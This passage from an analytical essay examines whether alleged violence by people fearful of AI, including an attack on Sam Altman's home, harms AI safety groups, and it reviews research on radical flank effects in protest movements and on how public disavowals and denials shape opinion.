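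Support for violence against executives also comes from people with no connection to AI safety. Newsmax described extreme rhetoric in online communities that are hostile to corporations and to AI. The model Moreno-Gama mentioned to the podcast was Mangione, whose alleged victim ran a health insurance company and whose admirers are angry about the cost of medical care. Moreno-Gama could have found hostility to powerful executives, and an example of how to act on it, in many places. The charging documents don't mention PauseAI, Stop AI or any AI safety researcher.

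### Two other cases

Stop AI had to account for its founder Sam Kirchner in its statement. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, then 27, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Kirchner had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, a Stop AI leader, during an internal dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. He then disappeared, and was still missing when Goldman wrote about the case five months later.

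Kirchner's connection to a campaign group was far closer than Moreno-Gama's. He started Stop AI, took part in its protests at OpenAI and helped decide what it stood for. Stop AI had only a handful of leaders, so his conduct is fair evidence about the group's judgement. It is weaker evidence about PauseAI, which had expelled him more than a year earlier because he wanted to break the law, and almost no evidence about researchers who study how AI models work internally.

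The group known as the Zizians came out of the rationalist community, where several of them had attended events and absorbed ideas about AI risk. They gathered around a blogger who called herself Ziz and combined those ideas with radical veganism and a theory about the two halves of the brain. They turned against the community's institutions years before the killings, and in 2019 police arrested four of them at a protest outside an event held by one of those institutions. By early 2025, investigators had linked the group to six deaths. Two were associates of the group, and the others were a landlord in California, an associate's parents in Pennsylvania and a border patrol agent in Vermont.

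None of those four worked on AI, and their deaths had no obvious connection to stopping AI. The violence linked to the Zizians is the hardest to attribute to fear of AI, even though they had the closest social ties to the networks behind AI safety.

| Case | Tie to the field | What authorities or witnesses allege | Connection of the violence to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zizians, 2022–2025 | Several had taken part in the rationalist community, then fell out with it | Killings of a landlord, a couple and a border agent | None obvious |
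| Sam Kirchner, November 2025 | Co-founded Stop AI | Assault on a colleague and threats to murder people at OpenAI | Close, since he campaigned to stop OpenAI |
| Daniel Moreno-Gama, April 2026 | Posted in public forums | Attempted murder of Altman and a guard | Close, according to prosecutors; his lawyer blames psychosis |

A commentator can make the field look dangerous by combining the social ties from one case with the motive from another. Someone who read about all three cases in one article could conclude that members of AI safety organisations had killed people to stop AI, which no one has alleged in any of the cases.

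### Does apocalyptic language invite violence?

Weiss-Blatt thinks the attack was predictable. She told Goldman that if figures such as Eliezer Yudkowsky keep telling people that humanity is about to die out, nobody should be surprised when a listener resorts to something extreme. She says young, anxious people looking for a purpose can be radicalised even if nobody calls for violence. She also pointed to a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore urges activists to understand how little time may be left.

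She argues that a person could come to see violence as justified without anyone telling him to act. He becomes convinced that AI will soon kill everyone, then decides that a few identifiable people are responsible and that protests and laws won't stop them in time. Most people accept that force can be justified to save innocent lives, so he may conclude that violence is permitted, or even that he has a duty to commit it.

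The usual reply is that the last step fails because violence wouldn't work. Several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, and killing one executive wouldn't stop the other companies. Although Yudkowsky's own proposal mentioned airstrikes, it called for governments to enforce an international agreement, because he thought stopping only one developer or country would be useless.

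Moreno-Gama had already made this reply himself. He told the podcast that violence wasn't practical, and if prosecutors are right, he changed his mind within months. A practical objection to violence restrains someone only as long as they believe it. Aguirre's statement ruled out violence "of any kind", so it doesn't depend on whether a desperate person thinks violence would work.

Another reply is that hardly anyone who fears AI becomes violent. In late 2025, 53% of American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, which would be roughly 140 million people. Even if most of them held that opinion lightly, very few have attacked anyone over it, so the belief is almost useless for predicting who will be violent.

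It doesn't show that the rhetoric is harmless, because something can cause a rare event and still leave it rare. Suppose that hearing apocalyptic warnings makes a person *r* times as likely to carry out an attack as he would otherwise have been. Among people who have heard the warnings, the share of attacks that wouldn't have happened without them is

(r − 1) / r

If the warnings raise the risk by a tenth, they account for about 9% of those attacks. If they double it, they account for half, and if they multiply it by ten, they account for 90%. These shares are the same whether the original risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion. The dispute is therefore about *r*, the factor by which the warnings multiply the risk, and three very different cases are far too few to estimate it.

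Mental illness makes *r* even harder to estimate. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, he might have fixed on some other danger if nobody had talked about AI, and attacked someone else or harmed himself. The warnings would then have influenced whom he attacked without making an attack more likely. But a disturbed person still gets his ideas from somewhere, so illness alone is too convenient an explanation for campaigners, just as rhetoric alone is for their opponents.

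By contrast, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want regulation or a pause. His example is the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early 19th century. He says they opposed the way machinery was disrupting their lives, not machinery itself, and turned to violence after nobody listened. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups, and that ignoring their concerns could breed resentment.

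Weiss-Blatt wants campaigners to raise less alarm, whereas Lubrano wants people who are alarmed to get a hearing. The attack fits both accounts, since Moreno-Gama had heard the warnings and also seems to have lost hope in peaceful methods. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, in effect agrees with Lubrano when she says non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". That is plausible, but a group can offer an outlet only to people who want to take part, and Moreno-Gama stayed on the edge of the two such groups within his reach.

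Much of the disagreement depends on whether the warnings are true. If AI might kill everyone, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than an occasional attack would, and few people would ask a virologist to hide a coming pandemic in case someone threatened a laboratory. If the danger is imaginary, the warnings have no benefit that could justify even a small risk of violence. Weiss-Blatt regards them as panic and Yudkowsky regards them as true and urgent, so the two could agree on the size of *r* and still disagree about what Yudkowsky should say.

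They might agree more easily about language that assigns guilt. At a conference in 2025, a Stop AI protester called a particular person a murderer, which is a claim about who deserves punishment. Campaigners can drop such accusations without weakening their warning that the technology could end humanity. The document police found contained both an argument about extinction and a list of names. Researchers who believe the argument can hardly stop making it, but they can make it without listing names.

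The case against apocalyptic language also applies to some of the people who build AI. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and after the attack he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Those positions are consistent, since one can take a danger seriously and discuss it calmly. But if warnings of extinction radicalise people, a warning from the head of OpenAI should be among the most powerful, because he is especially well placed to know the danger.

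### What the attack did to the field's reputation

Nobody knows how the attack affected public opinion of AI safety. The Annenberg Public Policy Center polled Americans about AI before and after it, but no pollster seems to have asked both times what people thought of PauseAI, Stop AI or AI safety researchers. Answers about fear of AI don't measure this, since someone could be as worried as before and still decide that the campaigners are dangerous.

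A before-and-after poll would have been of limited use anyway, because most Americans had probably never heard of either group and had no opinion to change. A better test could use the two versions of the Associated Press story. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the same text under either the "AI doomer" headline or the one about the murder charge, omit the groups' denials for half the readers of each headline, and then ask everyone what they think of people who campaign for a pause. This would measure the effects of the label and the denials separately.

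Elmore told Goldman that she expects the problem to shrink as the public learns more about AI and becomes less likely to confuse peaceful campaigners with violent individuals. Knowing more should help, but it won't necessarily make people like campaigners more. People who already dislike a group tend to see its members as all alike when one of them does something bad.

The clearest recorded effect is within the campaign groups. Sizemore said that some Stop AI members were anxious about being too closely associated with the attack. If those members leave, outsiders will judge Stop AI by the members who stay, as they may judge effective altruism by the people who still call themselves effective altruists.

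## Do radical campaigners help or hurt moderate ones?

A radical group can improve or damage how people see the more moderate groups in its movement, which researchers call the radical flank effect. A group that blocks motorways can make one that holds marches look reasonable by contrast. But people may also judge the two together, so that the marchers lose support over something they didn't do, which is called contamination. The Stop AI members who worried about being linked to the attack on Altman's home feared contamination.

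Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, traces the term "radical flank" to Haines, who wrote in 1984 about the funding of American civil rights groups. He argued that the more radical black organisations of the 1960s had led white donors to give more to moderate ones such as the NAACP. Martin Luther King's organisation was among the radical ones, so a group can be a radical flank in its own time and look moderate later.

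Cause and effect are hard to separate in historical cases, a problem that experiments avoid. For example, a moderate group's success may look like the result of a rival's radical tactics, when in fact the struggling rival turned radical because the moderate group was already winning the public's attention.

### Experiments with invented groups

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In the first, 1,116 people read about an invented animal rights group. It demanded either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals. Its tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocking traffic, dousing streets with animal blood and, in some cases, advocating violence against farmers. The demands and tactics were each assigned at random. Everyone then read the same description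 of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations.

The second experiment, with 1,656 people, did the same for the climate movement. The radical activists in the experiment damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

| What people thought of the peaceful second group | When the first group was peaceful | When the first group was radical in its tactics | Difference in standard deviations |
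|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Animal rights: identification with the group | 4.09 | 4.44 | 0.20 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| Climate: identification with the group | 53.8 | 59.0 | 0.17 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the group | 48.9 | 53.1 | 0.13 |

In both experiments, the contrast with radical tactics increased support for the peaceful group, but the gains were small. With a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, the typical person who had read about radical tactics supported the peaceful group more than about 56% of the other participants did. The radical group lost far more support than the peaceful group gained. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell from 3.94 to 2.99, four times the peaceful group's gain.

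Radical demands reduced support for the group that made them even more than radical tactics did. Its support fell from 4.46 to 2.53 in the first experiment, but support for the peaceful group showed no clear change in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats actions as better evidence than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good.

This result counts against a common defence of extreme statements, that they make milder proposals look sensible by widening the range of ideas people consider acceptable. Someone who makes extreme demands but breaks no laws resembles the group with radical demands and peaceful tactics. If the results carry over, Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on rogue data centres did little to help a colleague who was asking for safety tests, though it may not have hurt the colleague either. The comparison is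 loose because he was proposing that governments use force, which sounds more like a violent tactic than a ban on eating meat does.

Radical tactics also seemed to help the peaceful group less when combined with radical demands. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the peaceful group by 0.42 points when the other group's demands were moderate and by 0.05 when they were radical. The climate experiment had the same pattern, with gains of 5.1 and 2.6 points. Chance could explain the difference in both experiments. If the difference is real, a group like Stop AI, which breaks the law and wants a permanent ban, would help moderate groups less than one that broke the law for a modest demand.

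Simpson and colleagues note that their design favoured contrast, since participants read about the two groups one after the other. They also found slight signs of contamination in the climate experiment. Radical tactics led people to think that others supported the peaceful group, and people who thought this tended to support it themselves. After accounting for this, the researchers found that the remaining effect of the tactics on support was negative.

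Other experiments have been less encouraging for moderates. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people fake newspaper articles about protests. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in a British study of 485 people, but in an American study of 455 the main result was lower support for the radicals. The largest experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, gave a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens descriptions of protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. It found no evidence that extreme tactics helped a more moderate group. If the researchers divided people evenly among the four protests and a control group, each group had about 1,600 people, enough to detect a gain as large as the one in the American experiments.

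### What disruption and violence do to the cause

The French experiment also found that extreme protests made people less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. Both effects were larger when the protests were more extreme.

Willer and Feinberg, who found the benefit to moderates, had also found in earlier work that people identify less with a cause when they see its protests as harmful or highly disruptive. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes the six experiments they ran with Chloe Kovacheff, on movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The researchers call this the activist's dilemma, because the actions that attract attention often drive supporters away. Earlier studies that Simpson and colleagues review also found that movements are generally worse at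 winning public support when their activists threaten violence or destroy property.

Some studies find that people's anger at radical protesters doesn't extend to the rest of their movement. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports research by Nylund and colleagues on 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. The researchers found that extreme tactics could turn people against the activists, but they found no evidence of lower support for the wider climate movement.

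People also overestimate how much a protest has changed their minds. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said that disruptive tactics reduced their support for efforts to address climate change, and 13% said the tactics increased it. But in an experiment, reminding some respondents of the protests did not change their beliefs about climate change. Many people who say a protest has put them off a cause may just mean that they dislike the protest.

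The damage may also be temporary. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* finds that disruptive protests could worsen attitudes towards animals in the short term, but cites newer research in which the backlash didn't last.

### Just Stop Oil on the M25

Between 7 and 11 November 2022, activists from the British climate group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab knew about the plan in advance and had YouGov survey 1,741 people on 4 November. YouGov began a second survey of the same people on 14 November, and 1,415 of them responded.

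Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and to identify with it more (p = 0.004).

The rise in support is easy to over-credit to the protest. For each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil, support for Friends of the Earth was 0.09 points higher. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so the protest could account for a rise in support of about

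0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02

Average support rose by 0.06 points. Even if the link were entirely causal, increased awareness of Just Stop Oil would explain only about a third of that rise.

The rest may have come from COP27, the United Nations climate summit, which began the day before the protests and lasted until 18 November. Social Change Lab argues that the summit can't explain the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth, because people who had learned more about Just Stop Oil didn't become more supportive of climate policies, as they should have if they had simply read more climate news. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because someone who followed the news closely that week could have read about both organisations and warmed to Friends of the Earth for reasons unrelated to Just Stop Oil. The survey had no control group of people who never heard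 about the protests.

Asking people about both organisations in the same survey may also have influenced their answers by sharpening the contrast between the two. *Protest movements*, a discussion on the effective altruism (EA) forum, includes the objection that surveys before and after major British protests are extremely open to bias from people giving the answers they think the researchers want.

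Social Change Lab also found signs of polarisation. Knowing more about Just Stop Oil tended to go with less support for climate policies among people who didn't identify much with Friends of the Earth, and with more support among people who did. The pattern was weak when the researchers looked only at changes over the two weeks.

### Sympathisers and opponents react differently

A German study, *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026), found a sharper split. The researchers used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets. They examined how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed what people wrote about Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised demonstrations. Because attitudes to Fridays for Future could have changed for many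 other reasons, they used the effect of coverage of Fridays for Future itself as a baseline.

On left-leaning sites, every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days raised the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future by 7%, while every ten articles about Fridays for Future lowered them by 10%. On right-leaning sites, every ten articles about Last Generation lowered the odds by 5%, and every ten about Fridays for Future raised them by 4%. Sympathetic readers seem to have contrasted the two groups, while hostile readers seem to have treated them as the same.

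The benefit to Fridays for Future didn't last. Over longer periods, its support on left-leaning sites grew half as fast with coverage of Last Generation as with coverage of its own activities. Commenters are also more political than most readers, so the public as a whole probably reacted less strongly.

Simpson and colleagues found no such split between Republicans and Democrats. Their participants had read short, even-handed descriptions of unfamiliar groups, whereas German readers had for years read newspapers that presented the activists in a particular light. The German result is probably the better guide to what happens once parts of the press oppose a movement.

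The effect of protests depends largely on how often people encounter them. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that experiments with unfamiliar groups capture a first reaction, such as annoyance, which may fade as people get used to the protesters. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from Britain, where participants read real news articles about disruptive protests. *Social movements and public opinion in the United States* found that most of the protests it studied had no measurable effect on opinion.

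### What decides the direction

A moderate group can gain from contrast only if people can tell it apart from the radical one. The animal rights experiment gives a rough idea of how many need to. Radical tactics raised support for the peaceful group by 0.24 points and lowered support for the radical group by 0.95. Suppose that a share *d* of the people who hear about the protest can tell the groups apart, and that everyone else blames both equally. The average effect on the moderate group is then

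0.24 × d − 0.95 × (1 − d)

This is zero when *d* is 0.95/1.19, or about 80%. If more than about one person in five confuses the groups, the moderates lose support overall. The assumption that confused people blame both groups equally is harsh, and a milder one would lower the 80% threshold.

People also have to know about a moderate group for the contrast with radicals to help it. Simpson and colleagues described the peaceful group to every participant, and about half of the British public already supported Friends of the Earth. Someone who has never heard of a moderate group can't compare one with the radicals, and can only form an opinion of the cause.

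Violence reliably hurts the group that uses it and may hurt the cause, but peaceful groups still benefited in experiments where the radicals threw stones. None of these studies included an attempted killing, so they are a poor guide to the effect of the attack on Altman's home.

### Why contrast is less likely in AI safety

These conditions are mostly unfavourable to the moderate groups in AI safety. The AI campaigners include groups with similar names, such as PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI, whereas few people would confuse Just Stop Oil with Friends of the Earth. Transformer reports that PauseAI US's director spoke at a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office called Stop the AI Race. Press reports about the attack on Altman's home then named PauseAI and Stop AI together. Social Change Lab warned effective altruist readers that the radical flank effect may work best in large movements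 where the distinction between radicals and moderates is much clearer.

Just Stop Oil was also probably far better known than any AI campaign group is. After the M25 protests, 92% of the survey's respondents said they had heard of it, though that figure is probably inflated. Most people who read about an AI protest are hearing of the groups for the first time, like the participants in experiments, so they may react with the annoyance that people familiar with climate protests have got over.

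Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit of a radical flank to shrink, and perhaps reverse, if a movement's opponents convince the public that its radicals and moderates are one group. Industry-linked accounts encouraged this view of AI safety in September 2026 when they called effective altruism a "doomer cult".

Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic share the fears of the campaigners who protest against their employers, a complication that the climate movement lacks. Someone put off by a blockade of OpenAI might then prefer a policy institute that asks for safety standards, as contrast predicts. They might equally start to sympathise with OpenAI, particularly if its staff also say that AI is dangerous and seem to be handling the danger calmly. In that case, a radical flank could help the companies more than it helps the moderate campaigners.

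Contrast with radicals is more likely to help moderates among officials, journalists and donors, who can tell the groups apart. Haines's evidence came from donors. A senator's adviser who had watched Stop AI block a doorway might be more willing to meet a policy institute the next day, but nobody has tested this.

The reaction to the attack on Altman's home suggests that violence doesn't repel everyone. Transformer found that people in AI safety were quick to condemn it, while many commenters on Reddit and Instagram joked about it or praised the attacker. These comments aren't a representative sample of public opinion, and people who cheer an attack on a rich executive may have no interest in pausing AI development. Their approval could still harm moderates if it convinced officials that the movement's supporters were dangerous.

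### The argument over protest inside the field

People in AI safety have argued for years about whether even peaceful protest harms their image. Opponents in the rationalist community fear that many people will first hear of extinction risk from a small crowd with odd placards and will dismiss it from then on. They argue that a chant, unlike a flyer or an article, can't show passers-by that respected scientists share the worry. They also think protests make it easy for AI companies to associate the whole field with vandals.

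Defenders reply that every large protest movement began with small protests, and that the critics are attributing their own discomfort to the public. Campaigners who hand out flyers report that the people they meet already dislike AI and at first suspect the volunteers of promoting it. Roughly a quarter to a half seem open to the argument about extinction. These are the campaigners' impressions of people who stopped to talk, so they don't show what everyone else on the street thought.

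Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. He worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also expects a broad movement to drop extinction risk for more popular causes, such as opposition to data centres. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First replied that Congress will act on AI regardless and that organised voters will determine what the law contains.

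Evidence from climate protests gives only limited support to Leicht's fear that radical campaigners will make moderate ones less credible. Most of the harm in those studies followed blockades, vandalism or violence, and PauseAI's marches are closer to the peaceful protests used as a comparison. Studies of protest tactics can't test his second worry, which is about what a movement would ask for.

One of the older arguments against protesting is now out of date. *Go mobilize*, an essay comparing AI protests with the campaign against genetically modified crops, found that small AI protests had received outsized media coverage but lacked political allies. Few policymakers then saw AI as an existential risk, and it was unclear whether any supported a pause. By September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had a bill to impose a pause.

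No survey or experiment seems to have measured what AI protests do to opinion of the field. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages, and Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* proposes more experiments of that kind. Researchers could instead adapt the design that Simpson and colleagues used, describing a Stop AI blockade to some people and a legal march to others before asking everyone about a policy institute. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, each group would need about

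2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.14² = 800 people

or 1,600 in all. Using the real names for half the participants and clearly different ones for the rest would show how much of any harm comes from confusing PauseAI with Stop AI. That means comparing two effects, which is noisier than measuring one, so detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between them would take about 1,600 people in each of four groups, or 6,400 in all.

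## Does disavowing a person by name change what people think?

A moderate group that doesn't want to be mistaken for a radical one can say so in public, and researchers can do the same when a well-known figure makes a claim they reject. Experiments with consumer brands suggest that such statements help when people already connect the two parties but can backfire when they don't. Memory experiments suggest that wording also matters, because people often forget the "not" in a denial. None of these experiments was about AI safety, so applying them to the field takes some guesswork.

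### Four kinds of disavowal

People use "disavow" for at least four different acts, and each of them leaves something unsaid.

| Act | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning a deed | The Future of Life Institute rejected all violence after the attack on Sam Altman's home | Whether the speaker had any connection to the attacker |
| Denying membership | PauseAI said the suspect had never been a member | Whether the group's ideas influenced him |
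| Rejecting a named person's views | A researcher might say that Eliezer Yudkowsky is wrong about airstrikes | Whether the two still work together or share donors |
| Cutting ties | Stop AI removed both of its founders | What the group thinks of the founders' views |

A group that confuses these acts can end up responding to an accusation nobody made. For example, when PauseAI denied that the suspect was a member, it did not address Nirit Weiss-Blatt's objection to how campaigners talk about doom.

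Outsiders can check the membership rules and expulsion dates that a group publishes, but they can't check what a researcher privately believes. A rejection of someone's views is therefore only as convincing as the reasons given for it. Cutting ties is more convincing because it usually means giving something up, but it requires an existing tie. AI safety has no formal membership, so researchers who disagree with Yudkowsky can't expel him from the field.

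### The case for naming

The Algemeiner's *Disclaimers Cannot Excuse Politicians Who Court Extremists* (2026) makes the case for naming in electoral politics. It argues that a candidate who has associated with an extremist owes voters more than a general disclaimer. The candidate should say which views they now disagree with, why those views are wrong, and either what changed their mind or why they chose the association anyway. It adds that if a candidate won't do this, voters should judge them by what they refused to say.

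This is a sensible standard for a general disclaimer, because almost anyone would issue one. Suppose that after a violent attack, 99% of the groups that truly oppose violence condemn it, and so do 90% of the groups that quietly approve, since silence would look terrible. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A condemnation should then multiply a listener's odds that the group opposes violence by

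0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

and silence should multiply them by

0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1

A group gains almost nothing by condemning the attack, but would lose a great deal by failing to.

Criticising a colleague by name is rarer, so it is more informative. Suppose 40% of the researchers who think Yudkowsky is wrong would say so publicly, and only 5% of those who agree with him would pretend to disagree. If a researcher criticises him by name, the odds that they really disagree go up by a factor of 0.40/0.05, or 8. If they stay silent, the odds are multiplied by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, which is weak evidence that they agree. The Algemeiner's rule therefore suits candidates, whom reporters question and who are expected to answer, but it would be unfair to a researcher whom nobody has asked.

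Disavowing someone by name also shows that people in the field disagree. Observers more readily blame a whole group for one member's behavior when the group looks like a single unit, and an open argument between two members suggests it isn't. Public disagreement should help most with people who have no strong feelings about the field, since hostile observers tend to see a group as uniform whenever a member behaves badly.

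### The case against naming

Disavowing a person by name repeats the connection it is meant to deny. One theory is that Procter & Gamble's efforts to refute a rumour that it supported Satan worship helped customers remember the rumour. PauseAI's count of the suspect's messages likewise gave reporters a reason to mention the group.

A disavowal can also imply that there was a connection. When Muslims are asked to condemn an attack by strangers, agreeing can seem to concede that they had something to answer for. If a researcher in Toronto announced without prompting that she rejected airstrikes on data centres, some listeners would wonder why she needed to.

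Each researcher who disavows Yudkowsky by name also makes it harder for colleagues to stay silent. In the example above, silence was weak evidence of agreement because most researchers who disagreed with him kept quiet. If 90% of them spoke up, silence would multiply the odds of disagreement by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and someone who had just been busy that week would look like a supporter.

Finally, disavowing someone by name can split allies who agree on most things. Yudkowsky has many admirers in AI safety, and some of them may resent an attack on him more than they dislike what he said. Cutting ties can have worse results. The two people expelled from PauseAI went on to found Stop AI, which PauseAI doesn't control.

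### When a denial helps a company and when it backfires

The most relevant experiments concern companies whose competitors are in trouble. Roehm and Tybout tested what such a company should say, and *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects*, a master's thesis by Arway (2019), describes the results. A denial helped if the competitor's scandal had already damaged people's opinion of the company, but did harm if it hadn't. Roehm and Tybout write that "denial will boomerang if no spillover has occurred."

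One test used a scandal about Nike. When the researchers prompted participants to think about the differences between Nike and Reebok, the participants considered Reebok less likely to be involved in anything similar. People thinking this way don't already suspect Reebok, so a denial from the company can only make them suspicious.

The theory behind the experiments explains why timing matters. A scandal spreads from one brand to another only if people think of the second brand when they hear about the first and regard the scandal as evidence about the second. A denial makes everyone who hears it think of the second brand. It may also suggest that the scandal is relevant, since companies don't normally deny things that have nothing to do with them.

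Whether a denial helps on average therefore depends on who hears it. Let *s* be the share of the audience who have already made the connection, *b* the benefit of the denial for each of them, and *h* the harm for everyone else. The average effect is

s × b − (1 − s) × h

which is positive when

s > h / (b + h)

If the benefit and the harm are the same size, disavowing a person by name helps overall only if more than half of the audience already connects that person with the field. If the harm is half the benefit, the share only has to be more than a third.

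This is a reason for AI safety groups to deny an accusation in the same place it appears. Readers of an article linking PauseAI to an attack have already seen the link, so a denial there carries little risk of spreading it. An advertising campaign telling the general public that AI safety is separate from effective altruism (EA) would be a poor idea, because very few Americans know what EA is and most would first learn of the connection from the ads.

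In an example from outside the laboratory, salmonella at the Peanut Corporation of America led to the recall of more than 3,900 products in 2009. Jars of peanut butter from the big supermarket brands weren't among them, but their sales fell anyway. Arway reports that Peter Pan, which had its own contamination scandal in 2007, advertised the changes it had made since then and lost 45% of its sales, while Skippy kept quiet and lost 54%. This fits the advice to speak once the damage has spread, but the two brands had different histories and customers, and something other than the advertising could easily account for the nine-point difference.

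Publicity can also make things worse for the company at fault. The American Marketing Association warns that apologising after a recall may draw more attention to the crisis, and it advises similar companies to avoid comparisons with the one in trouble. That advice seems to contradict the experience of Peter Pan, which stressed how it differed from the troubled company, a strategy marketing researchers call differentiation. Arway thinks this was the right choice because the scandal had already hurt Peter Pan. The alternative is bolstering, in which a company reminds people of its own good record. *Mitigating negative spillover effects in a product-harm crisis* reports two experiments that compared both strategies with silence. The experiments tested market leaders and their challengers separately because the best strategy may depend on a company's position.

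A researcher could use bolstering by describing the tests she runs on AI models instead of saying that she isn't like Yudkowsky. This wouldn't answer a reporter who asked her directly about his comments on airstrikes, but it would avoid raising the subject with people who hadn't heard of them.

#### Preparing before an accusation

Einwiller and Johar (2013), citing a 1981 experiment, say that denying a false claim after it has spread is difficult and has proved ineffective. They say this is a particular problem when no obvious outside party is responsible for the situation. They see more promise in inoculation, which means preparing people for a false accusation before they hear it. An AI campaign group could do this by publishing its rules on violence, and how it deals with people who break them, before anyone asks about them.

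Inoculation suits false accusations. When an accusation is true, companies can disclose the problem first, a tactic called "stealing thunder". Einwiller and Johar review earlier research which found that this makes a company more credible and the crisis seem less severe. PauseAI and Stop AI therefore needed different tactics. PauseAI faced what it considered a false suggestion that the suspect was one of its own. Stop AI did have a founder who allegedly assaulted a colleague, and it would probably have looked better if it had explained this fully before reporters started investigating.

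### How people lose the word "not"

People usually understand a denial when they read it, but may later remember it as its opposite. *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"* (Mayo, Schul and Burnstein, 2004) tested two theories of how people store denials. In one, people convert a denial into a positive statement, storing "Tom is not guilty" as "Tom is innocent". In the other, they store "Tom is guilty" with a mental tag meaning "not". If they later lose the tag, they remember Tom as guilty.

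The researchers analysed responses from 203 of the 224 people in their second experiment. Participants read short descriptions of people, such as "Tom is not a tidy person", and judged whether a behaviour fitted each description. They got more than 90% of these judgements right, so they understood the denials. After a five-minute word game, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to write down the original descriptions.

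Participants forgot the denial more often when the trait had no clear opposite. They forgot it in 14% of cases for traits like "warm", whose opposite is "cold", and in 38% for traits like "responsible", which has no equally obvious opposite. The gap was wider when the denial used the word "not" (10% against 45%) than when a red background marked the description as false (19% against 30%).

If the results carry over to public statements, a denial is much safer when what it denies has a clear opposite. People can remember "We are not violent" as "they are peaceful". "We are not a cult" and "I am not an effective altruist" have no obvious opposites, so listeners may remember only "cult" and "effective altruist". In those cases it would be safer to say what is true instead, for example that a laboratory's staff come from a dozen universities and disagree about how dangerous AI is.

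Ruth Mayo, the study's lead author, has given similar advice about the myth that Saddam Hussein was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Nyhan's blog (2008), she recommended a statement about the attacks that didn't mention Hussein, but admitted that such a statement might not be entirely accurate and that a denial or silence is sometimes the only real option. A group in AI safety would have the same trouble if a reporter asked whether a named suspect had been a member, because any honest answer has to include a yes or a no.

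Later research by members of the same group makes the advice less certain. Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) found that repeated denials can impair people's memory of the thing denied, which is the opposite of what a group would fear. *Correction of Evident Falsehood Requires Explicit Negation*, by Weil, Schul and Mayo, counts against trying to correct a falsehood without mentioning it. All of this research also used simple statements. Participants in the 2004 experiment had no reason to care whether Tom was tidy, but someone who follows AI politics might remember very well who denounced whom.

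A denial can also fail with people who remember it perfectly. Kapferer's *Denials* reviews research showing that a rumour can affect people who don't believe it. Innuendo persuaded people less than a direct accusation, but it still left a negative impression, even when its source had little credibility. In an experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, participants read about a politician's sudden resignation. Those who also read innuendo linking it to a scandal investigation viewed him less favourably than a control group did.

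The line about campaign groups "facing questions" after the attack on Altman's home was innuendo of this kind. It contains no specific accusation for a group to deny, so a group can only describe its connection to the suspect, as PauseAI did.

### What experiments on politicians add

Politicians often have to decide whether to disavow an unpopular supporter, but the closest experiment tested the reverse, a famous politician disavowing a lesser-known one. In October 2022, more than 1,300 American adults read about an invented candidate called Terry Mitchell. *The Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences* (Blatte, Piccoli and Zachem) reports that Donald Trump's endorsement made the average voter less likely to support a Republican candidate, mostly because of how Democrats reacted. Trump's disavowal of the candidate had no effect on voting, according to their blog post for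 LSE (2024).

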